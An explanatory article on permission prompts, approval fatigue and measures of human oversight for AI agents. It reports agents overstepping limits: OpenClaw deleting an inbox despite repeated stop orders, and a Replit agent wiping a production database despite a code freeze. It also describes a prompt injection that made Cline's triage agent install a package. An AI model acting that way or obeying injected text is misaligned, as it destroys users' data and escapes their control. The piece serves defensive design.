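# Designing interfaces that show users the security decisions of AI agents without overwhelming them

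## What an AI agent asks its user to decide

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes actions for a user over several steps. A chatbot replies to a request with text, but an agent can also look up a flight in the user's calendar, compare fares, book a car and charge a credit card. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software in this way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and can manage an inbox, a calendar and chat messages, according to Krebs on Security (2026). As agents do more of this work alone, they more often reach steps that their users might have refused.

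The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values it needs. A second program, the host application, passes the call to the service that offers the tool and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. Many products format these calls using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its developer kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In a sample call from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model calls `get_weather` with the value "New York" and receives the temperature and sky conditions.

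The host application sits between an agent's request and its execution, so software there can hold back a call. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that inspects each call at this point and then forwards it, blocks it or asks the user to decide.

### The steps of one errand

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a ride to the airport, answer a colleague's email and tidy the downloads folder. The agent might make nine tool calls. Some of them require a security decision, meaning a choice to allow, refuse or limit an action that could expose data, cost money or do damage.

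| Tool call | Security decision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Friday's calendar | Yes | Private data |
| Look up ride prices | Borderline | The ride company learns a pick-up address |
| Book a car for $62 | Yes | Money |
| Open the colleague's email | Yes | Private data, and text that someone else wrote |
| Send a reply | Yes | Disclosure: the message leaves the user's control |
| List the files in the folder | No | Nothing changes |
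| Move invoices into a subfolder | No | The user can move them back |
| Run a script that renames 200 photos | Yes | Running code: the script could do far more than rename |
| Delete duplicate files | Yes | Deletion |

Most of the reasons in the right-hand column match the categories that Yan chose for people without a software background: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan derived these categories from 538 tools. Running code fits poorly in such a list because it is a method that can have many different effects. For example, a script may rename photos, or it may delete them and email copies to a stranger.

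Opinions differ on which actions need a person's approval. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, ranks actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them. Reading files and logs is in the lowest tier and needs no approval; sending an email needs a person's approval of that exact email; deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. Yan treats reading a bank record as a decision for the user, because the information is sensitive even though nothing changes. Both positions are reasonable for the files they cover, but a designer who applies one rule for reading to both source code and bank statements will get one of them wrong.

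The user's request matters as well. The traveller wanted the $62 ride. If the agent also bought $30 travel insurance on the same card, that would be overreach, an action that goes beyond what the task called for. The two calls could look almost identical to a program that checks only for spending.

### Four places to decide, and the sandbox beneath them

Users can settle these questions before the agent starts by setting standing rules. Each rule sets whether the agent may take a certain kind of action freely, must ask first, or may never take it. The traveller might let the agent read the calendar, require it to ask before spending any money, and forbid it to delete files outside the downloads folder.

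Once the agent is running, an automated reviewer, which is a model that checks each proposed action, can allow the action, block it or refer it to the user. A permission prompt goes straight to the user, and the agent waits until they allow or refuse the action. A design uses per-action approval if it shows such a prompt for every action it covers. After the agent has acted, the user can still read the trace (the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, tool calls and results) and undo what went wrong if that is possible, as it is for the invoices in the wrong subfolder but not for the email.

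Products combine these mechanisms. In the errand, the calendar read could pass under an allow rule, the booking could trigger a prompt under an ask rule, and an automated reviewer could examine the renaming script. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) counted such mechanisms in 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fifteen systems let users approve actions while the agent ran, 14 let them write policies, and 16 let them set the agent's scope, such as the folders it may open. None used a model to check each action against the user's original request. The zero reflects a narrow category, since Yan says deployed coding agents already have automated review and names Claude Code's auto mode as an example.

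A sandbox underlies all four. It is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, and it does not evaluate individual actions. If the sandbox contains only the downloads folder, a faulty script can ruin that folder but not the family photos elsewhere on the disk, whatever the user clicked. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would not run an agent like OpenClaw without a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), an isolated network and strict firewall rules. He said many people install it on a laptop with none of these protections.

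A sandbox is limited too, because the agent needs the email service to answer the colleague, and a sandbox that lets it send one message through that service will also let it send a bad one. The UT Austin slides give the example of a program that publishes students' grades, where the operating system cannot check whether a grade is correct.

### "Confirm before acting"

Users often try to set a limit by writing it into the conversation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting messages anyway.

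The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes. She lost hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, speaking on stage at a conference, described the loss as the entire inbox (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

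Yue's explanation was compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software replaces older parts with a shorter version. Her instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost. She was not certain this was the only cause, because she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files and thought she might have missed something.

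Whatever the full cause, her sentence was a request. It was in the same body of text as the emails and the agent's own notes, and it worked only as long as the model received it and complied. A rule against deletion in the host application, or read-only access to the email account, would have been a boundary. Compaction would not have affected either one, because both are enforced outside the conversation. Windows Central reports that the agent apologized and claimed to have saved a "hard rule" to its memory, to show the plan and get approval before executing. That rule has the same weakness as her request, because it is also text that the model has to read and follow.

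Stopping an agent involves the same distinction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, "stop" alone would have triggered that response, while "Stop don't do anything" went to the model as further conversation. An ordinary chat window doesn't show a panicking user whether the software will act on her message directly or pass it to the model.

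In an earlier and more damaging case, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It had been told repeatedly to freeze the code, but on the ninth day of the project it ran a destructive command against the live database. The UT Austin slides describe the freeze as an instruction that the model could ignore, and propose a check in code that rejects the command. Wang and colleagues trace the accident to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production data during development work. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, the missing safeguard was outside the model.

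Products do not always show users whether an instruction is a request to the agent or a rule that the application enforces. Claude Code users can write "Never delete files" in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of ordinary-language instructions that the agent reads. Wang and colleagues compare this kind of enforcement to asking the agent to promise to behave. Claude Code also has allow, ask and deny rules, which the application itself enforces, so a ban on deleting files is binding only if the user sets it there.

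Software is well suited to enforcing limits on what an agent can reach, but a model or the user still has to judge what the user meant. A rule that lets an agent read one project folder is quick to check and unambiguous. Whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in that folder, as Wang and colleagues point out, depends on what the user keeps there and how they work, which a simple rule can't take into account.

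### Why phone permissions are a poor guide

Phone apps ask for permissions from a short list, such as the camera, contacts or location, and the developer has fixed in advance what the app does with them. An agent's list of permissions is longer, and the agent composes its actions from the user's request while it works, with new sub-goals turning up on the way. Wang and colleagues argue that no user can list beforehand every permission a task will need. The set of tools can also change during a session, since an MCP server may announce new ones at any time. According to Yan, no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully describe its effects.

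AI agents also take many more actions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a programmer asks Claude Code to reorganise the login part of an application, and that one request can set off dozens of permission prompts for file changes, commands and calls to other services.

The biggest difference is that text an agent reads can change what it does. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, web page or file. The model receives these instructions alongside the user's and may follow them as if the user had written them.

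Krebs on Security recounts an attack of this kind on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its makers had set up an agent to sort incoming problem reports, which anyone could file. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed one whose title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get the malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

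Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", is that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In the airport errand, the agent can already read the calendar and send messages, so it meets all three conditions as soon as it opens the colleague's email. The user approved an agent that answers mail, but she had no way to approve in advance what the next email might tell it to do.

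### Who requires the question

The MCP specification of July 28, 2026 comes closest to an industry rule on consent. Under it, there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny tool calls, and applications "SHOULD" present confirmation prompts and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In technical standards, a capitalized SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that developers may set aside for good reasons, rather than a requirement, which is marked MUST. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the consent language since the previous revision, of November 2025.

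The general overview of the Model Context Protocol is stricter, stating that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Taken literally, this would require the traveller to answer nine prompts, including one for listing the contents of a folder. But the overview's conventions make words like "must" binding only when they are in all capitals, and this one is in lower case. The overview also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. The tools page recommends confirmation for "sensitive operations" and leaves each application to decide which operations are sensitive.

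Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is legally binding but covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The article does not require a prompt before each action, and an agent that books cars and tidies folders would normally fall outside the high-risk class. These obligations do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, moved them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month.

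### Two ways to fail the user

Neither text settles how an agent should ask, and a design can leave the user uninformed in two ways. The agent may never ask, so the user notices a problem only when emails start disappearing from the inbox. Or the agent may ask with a prompt that shows a tool name and a file path, from which the user cannot tell that their photos are about to be deleted. Yan stresses this second problem, in which people have to judge spending, publishing and deletion from technical names that do not express any of those things.

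A design can also overwhelm the user with so many prompts that she answers them without reading, a decline in scrutiny known as approval fatigue. Her answers are still recorded as consent, even to things she never considered. Attempts to inform the user better tend to worsen this problem. Printing the whole renaming script in the prompt would help a traveller who can read code and has the time, but it would give every traveller another page to get through before the car arrives.

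## Why repeated prompts stop being read

Approval fatigue can have at least four causes, which need different remedies. For example, giving the prompt a new colour will help little if users ignore it because the last two hundred prompts were harmless.

### Four causes of the same click

Habituation is the gradual weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) traces it to an unconscious comparison in the brain. When a person first sees a warning, the brain stores a model of it. They then pay less attention to warnings that match the model, though their attention returns when a warning looks different. The model also fades with time, so some of the response returns after a break from the warnings. Someone who has seen the same grey warning box thirty times today may recognise it without reading the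 words.

Users can also learn from experience that prompts rarely matter. Someone who reads every prompt for a week and never finds one that mattered has good reason to expect that the next won't either. Researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. It depends on how often the prompts turn out to matter, which redesigning the prompt does not change.

Even the first prompt interrupts the user's work. Reading it takes time, and refusing may stall the job she wanted done, so she may find that reading isn't worth the effort and just click "Allow".

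A user who relies on automation judges the agent instead of checking each action. After six correct bookings, she assumes the seventh is correct too. Her trust may be justified, since people treat competent colleagues the same way, or the agent may be less reliable than she thinks.

| Cause | Expected behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention falls with each prompt that looks the same, and partly returns after a break or a change of design | Show fewer prompts and vary their appearance |
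| Learned harmlessness | Users ignore the kinds of prompt that are usually false alarms and heed the kinds that are usually right | Stop asking about harmless actions |
| Cost of interruption | Users approve quickly even at the start, and switch prompts off when they can | Ask at natural pauses, and make the question quick to answer |
| Reliance on automation | Approval rises with experience of the agent and falls after a visible mistake | Show users the agent's errors and have its work checked independently |

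The causes usually occur together, and few of the experiments below can separate them completely, but some results fit one cause much better than another.

### Browser warnings in ordinary use

Web browsers interrupted people with security questions long before agents did. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, using statistics the browsers collected from consenting users. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

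| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that installs malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six warnings most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the common belief that people ignore them. The exception was a certificate warning, which appears when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set it up badly. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false certificate warning. The malware and phishing warnings, by contrast, relied on a list that was almost never wrong. Users were more likely to ignore the warning that was often a false alarm, as learned harmlessness would predict.

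Chrome's counts also allow a rough check on whether habituation explains the difference between 23% and 70%. Over about a month, copies of the browser that showed any malware warnings showed an average of 2.8, while those that showed any certificate warnings showed an average of 3.7. One extra exposure can hardly explain the difference. However, the two warnings had different designs, and people may have been seeing certificate warnings for years.

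Untrusted certificates caused 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, making them the most common type, and users clicked through these warnings 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and users clicked through those warnings 57.4% of the time. Users also dismissed the untrusted-certificate warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they offer another explanation. A site with an untrusted certificate triggers the warning on every visit, so its visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises them.

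Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates arises because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on each visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behavior produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Comparing approval rates between two agents can mislead in the same way, because a remembered answer removes later prompts from the count.

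Technical skill did not make people more careful. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Chrome users clicked through malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and that further steps rarely change their minds. If so, adding "Are you sure?" after an agent's prompt would interrupt users for longer but rarely change their decision.

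### Answers carried over from other dialogs

Users may already have a habit of answering prompts a certain way before an agent shows them one. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying its design and wording in a 2 × 2 × 3 experiment. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thought. Polite requests and button texts that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent, contrary to what the researchers expected from social psychology. The researchers used response times and visits to the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones, and concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept.

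Vance and colleagues call this carryover "generalization", meaning that the weakened response spreads to a stimulus the person has never met. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* cites a conference paper in which more than half of the users spent under 8 seconds on a notice. It also observes that reading a licence agreement has little point when declining means going without the software. People who have learned this from licence agreements may also skip reading an agent's prompt, even though they can decline it and often should.

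### Warnings that change their appearance

If habituation is the problem, a warning that changes its appearance should hold attention longer. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Their summary, quoted in Schneier's (2015) *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reports a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. Warnings that varied in appearance were substantially more resistant to habituation, both in the scanner and in a separate mouse-tracking experiment.

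Those measurements did not show what happens over several days. Vance and colleagues put 15 people in a scanner for half an hour on each of five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings never changed, while the rest varied, appearing with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom. On average, people rested their eyes on 9.1 points in each image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Attention to the varied warnings declined more slowly over the five days but did not recover better overnight.

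People who only glance at a familiar warning may still recognise the danger and refuse it, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure what people did. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the students saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They quizzed the students on this list and warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

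The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday. The 55 students whose warning always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. The other 47 saw a warning that changed every time, and their rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%. Varying the appearance reduced the decline by about two thirds, from 32 percentage points to 11.

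That benefit lasted for the 15 weekdays of the experiment, and nobody measured it afterwards. The researchers had sixteen designs and switched to a different four every four days, so they had just about enough new designs for the whole experiment. A product that people use for years would have to start repeating designs.

No app in the store ever did any harm, so the students could have learned that the risky permissions were harmless. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps were harmless for both groups, yet the group with varied warnings stayed much more careful. This answers the objection for the 21-point difference between the groups, but not for the 11 points that even the students with varied warnings lost. Those students could have learned that the permissions were harmless, or they could have tired of finding another app after every refusal.

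People would probably find it harder to spot risky requests from an agent. More than a third of the warnings in the app store listed a risky permission, and the students had memorised the four to look for. Someone supervising an agent may answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon without such a list, and nearly all of those prompts will be harmless.

Designers can also force users to notice the part of a dialog that matters. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, repeatedly showed people a dialog with useless text in one field, then replaced that text with information they needed to choose correctly. Some versions blocked the riskier button until the user had swiped the mouse across the field, retyped its text or waited for its letters to appear. People who saw versions of this kind were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision than those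 who saw the plain dialog. These versions also interrupt users more, and a programmer who had to retype a file path forty times a day would soon look for a way to turn the prompts off. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected retyping to be "quite annoying" and thought it might suit decisions where a mistake would be especially severe.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August, it reported 97% and inferred that many users were clicking by reflex (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The approval rate alone is not enough to support that inference, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

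The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give the period or counting method for either figure. Standing rules remove routine commands from the count, as Firefox's remembered decisions did, which alone should lower the approval rate, while better commands from newer models would raise it.

Anthropic reports that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably have nothing to do with security, since a user may want the feature built differently. But the rejections show that people will read and push back when a question concerns something they care about and comes before the work has started. The difference is more consistent with interruptions being disruptive than with users being generally unable to pay attention.

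Users' settings suggest the same thing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. These users probably noticed the prompts and found them too much trouble, since someone who no longer noticed them would have little reason to switch them off.

### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Testing whether people notice dangerous prompts requires knowing which prompts are dangerous, so Anthropic used a planted test prompt, a harmful-looking request that someone inserts on purpose and that never runs. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

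Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, so the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that people approve, was 86.4%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but the 17% matters too, because it means roughly five in six testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, before many prompts could have worn them down. Repetition within the session cannot explain most of those approvals. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, as Böhme and Köpsell's users did, or they may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

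This last possibility is the most serious objection to applying the result to ordinary users. The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier banking experiment in which two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. Having something at stake doubled the share who reacted. If it did the same here, still only about 27% would refuse the dangerous command. This is a rough analogy, but it suggests that low stakes explain only part of the failure rate. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

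Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether the testers recognized dangerous commands or were just cautious in general. Signal detection, the standard method for separating the two, requires the refusal rates for both safe and dangerous commands. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Ordinary users reject 3% of all their permission requests. If the testers also rejected 3%, then after 50 prompts they were treating a clearly dangerous command almost like any other.

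The early and late figures that show the decline over the session come from different testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when that command appeared. If it did not, fast clickers could have been overrepresented among those who had already answered 50 prompts. Anthropic also omits the size of each group, so readers cannot judge how precise the 5% figure is.

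Anthropic published the experiment in an announcement that its automated reviewer would replace manual approval as the default on several plans, so it had a reason to want human review to look weak. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside commentator, accepted that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and asked for independent confirmation only of the company's claims about prompt injection. His confidence about fatigue seems reasonable. The result points in the same direction as Vance and colleagues' field experiment, though the exact percentages are specific to this one artificial setting.

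The experiment can't show which remedy to use, because habituation, learned harmlessness and growing trust in the agent all predict that testers will refuse less often as harmless prompts accumulate. Varying the prompt's appearance for half the testers would have helped to isolate habituation, as it did in the app store.

### Lower scrutiny or earned trust

Evidence from real projects comes from code review. A programmer or agent who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone else reads before accepting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Their 11,429 reviews spanned about seven months of 2025.

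Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rose less between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Individually, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

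These figures are far below 97%. People set aside time to review a pull request, often hours after it arrives, and even the most experienced reviewers withheld approval more than half the time.

The researchers consider three explanations: rational trust, growing workload and habituation. They favour habituation under a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that if rational trust were the cause, approvals would have risen but reviewers would have kept inspecting as thoroughly as before.

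That argument is weaker than it looks, because comments on a line of code often point out faults. If the agents wrote better code, reviewers would find fewer faults, comment less and approve more without paying less attention. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly inspect its work less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all four of the main agents received updates during the period and that the study did not measure code quality. The typical size of a pull request stayed flat, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the changes got smaller, but doesn't show whether the code improved.

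Their comparison with human work makes it harder to explain the trend by habituation alone. In January 2025, reviewers on these projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. If reviewers had only grown numb to pull requests, they should have approved more from people too. Either the quality of agents' work or the reviewers' opinion of it had changed. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many defects were later found in the approved code. Yu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers their own approval trend next to data on later defects.

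Even earned trust has a limit in security decisions, because an agent's good record is evidence mainly about similar cases. Writing two hundred sound pull requests gives a reviewer real evidence about the agent's next one if it is similar, but sending two hundred harmless emails gives a user much less evidence about how the agent will respond to an email that carries a prompt injection.

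## How to measure whether users are still deciding

To find out whether users still weigh their answers, researchers have to measure two rates together. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that users approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, permitted requests that they approve. A good design has a low unsafe approval rate and a high legitimate approval rate.

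A user who reads nothing can score perfectly on one rate by refusing everything, or on the other by approving everything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates because a prompt that only made people reject more would otherwise look like an improvement.

Product logs usually give only the overall approval rate, which can be the same for careful and careless users. Suppose two users each receive 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and both approve 97%. The careful user refuses all 100 harmful requests, along with 2,900 harmless ones that she misjudges. The careless user refuses 3,000 requests at random and so catches only about three of the harmful ones.

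### Telling discernment from caution

Signal detection, which separates a user's ability to recognise danger from their general caution, assumes that each request gives the user some impression of danger. Harmful requests feel more dangerous on average, but some look innocent, and some harmless requests look alarming. The user refuses whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion. A nervous user sets a low criterion and refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless.

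The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impression of a harmful request and that of a harmless one:

d′ = z(refusal rate for harmful requests) − z(refusal rate for harmless requests)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A user who refuses both kinds of request equally often has a d′ of 0, whether she refuses 3% of them or 90%.

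In an invented example, users of design A refuse 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Users of design B refuse 80% and 40%, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. Design B stops more harmful requests because its users refuse more requests of both kinds, even though they are worse at telling the two apart. If design A's users also refused 40% of harmless requests, the formula predicts that they would refuse 95% of harmful ones, compared with design B's 80%.

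That prediction depends on the formula's assumption that impressions of harmful and harmless requests are equally spread out, which may be wrong. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested the assumption on professional airport screeners, whom they told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who did become stricter, the share of familiar prohibited items detected rose from 79% to 90%, and false alarms rose from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01. Nothing suggested that their eyesight or knowledge had got worse, so a valid measure of discernment should have stayed the same.

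Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure, d_a, beside d′:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(refusal rate for harmful requests) − s × z(refusal rate for harmless requests)]

Here s is the spread of impressions for harmless items divided by the spread for harmful ones. In the baggage tests it was about 0.5, perhaps because prohibited items vary so much in how hard they are to see. Harmful requests from agents probably vary a lot too, from a command that wipes a disk to an ordinary email with the wrong attachment. With s at 0.5, design A scores 1.36 and design B 1.22, so design A's lead nearly disappears. The wary version of design A would catch about 83% of harmful requests instead of 95%. The right value of s for permission prompts may be different, so a comparison between two designs is safest when the same design scores higher on both measures.

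Small studies can also produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of requests before calculating the rates.

### When harmful requests are rare

Neither measure reflects how often harmful requests occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, design A's users refuse 60 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of their refusals stop anything harmful. Design B's users stop 20 more harmful requests but refuse about 35,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,750 for each additional harmful request they stop. That could still be worthwhile if a harmful request would empty a user's bank account.

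At 100 prompts a day, a user of design A refuses about five requests a day, but she refuses a harmful one only about once every 17 days. She quickly finds out when she has refused a harmless request, because the agent stalls or asks again, but she may never learn that she was right to refuse a harmful one, because nothing happens. She learns that refusing is usually a mistake, so she refuses less, and her unsafe approval rate rises even though she can recognise danger as well as before.

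Better prompts alone can't fix this. For half of design A's refusals to be useful, its users would have to keep catching 60% of harmful requests while refusing only about one harmless request in 1,700. Reducing the number of harmless requests that reach users is easier. If rules and automated checks settled enough of them that one prompt in 20 was harmful, about 39% of the same users' refusals would be useful.

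People also get worse at spotting targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the real rate of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Experiments on permission prompts often make half the requests harmful to get enough data from each person, so they probably overestimate how well users spot harmful requests in practice.

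### Comprehension, time, workload and confidence

Hossain and colleagues' experiment shows what further measures add. Each of the 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four interfaces to judge six harmful and six harmless proposals from an agent. Some of the harmful proposals looked safe on their own but would have sent out data that the user had said not to share. The values in the d′ column come from applying the formula above to the pooled answers, so they don't reflect differences between people.

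| Prompt contents | Unsafe approval | Legitimate approval | d′ | Comprehension | Median time | Workload | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Description and exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
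| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

The unsafe approval rate fell by more than half from the first row to the last, while the legitimate approval rate fell by about six points. Since d′ rose at each step, greater caution does not seem to explain the whole improvement. The difference between the last two rows is much less certain. After adjustment, organising the facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With only 20 people per interface, the experiment was too small to show whether that change helped.

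Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to rank these designs because it depends on how many of the requests are harmful. The last interface had the highest accuracy, 80.8%, but only because half the requests were harmful. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the volunteers answered the same way, accuracy would be about 86% for the last interface and 92% for the short description. A user who approved every request would be 99.9% accurate.

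Comprehension questions test whether users understood what the agent was about to do. When a user wrongly approves an action, the answers help explain why. A user who misread the request needs a clearer prompt, while one who understood it may have disagreed about the risk or stopped caring. Ratings of how much control users feel they have can't replace these questions, because people can feel in control of decisions they get wrong.

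Decision time is harder to interpret. A fast answer may come from a practised reader or from someone who clicked without looking, so decision time is informative only alongside the two approval rates. It also shows how much of users' time the prompts take. At the medians in the table, answering 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the last interface.

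The workload column uses the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. The "raw" version averages the six ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Organising the facts made almost no difference to workload (43.0 against 44.3), but both detailed interfaces were far more demanding than the short description. The volunteers filled in the questionnaire after sessions of about 20 minutes, and people may find the same interface harder to tolerate over a full day.

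Confidence matters because a user who knows she is unsure can stop and check. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

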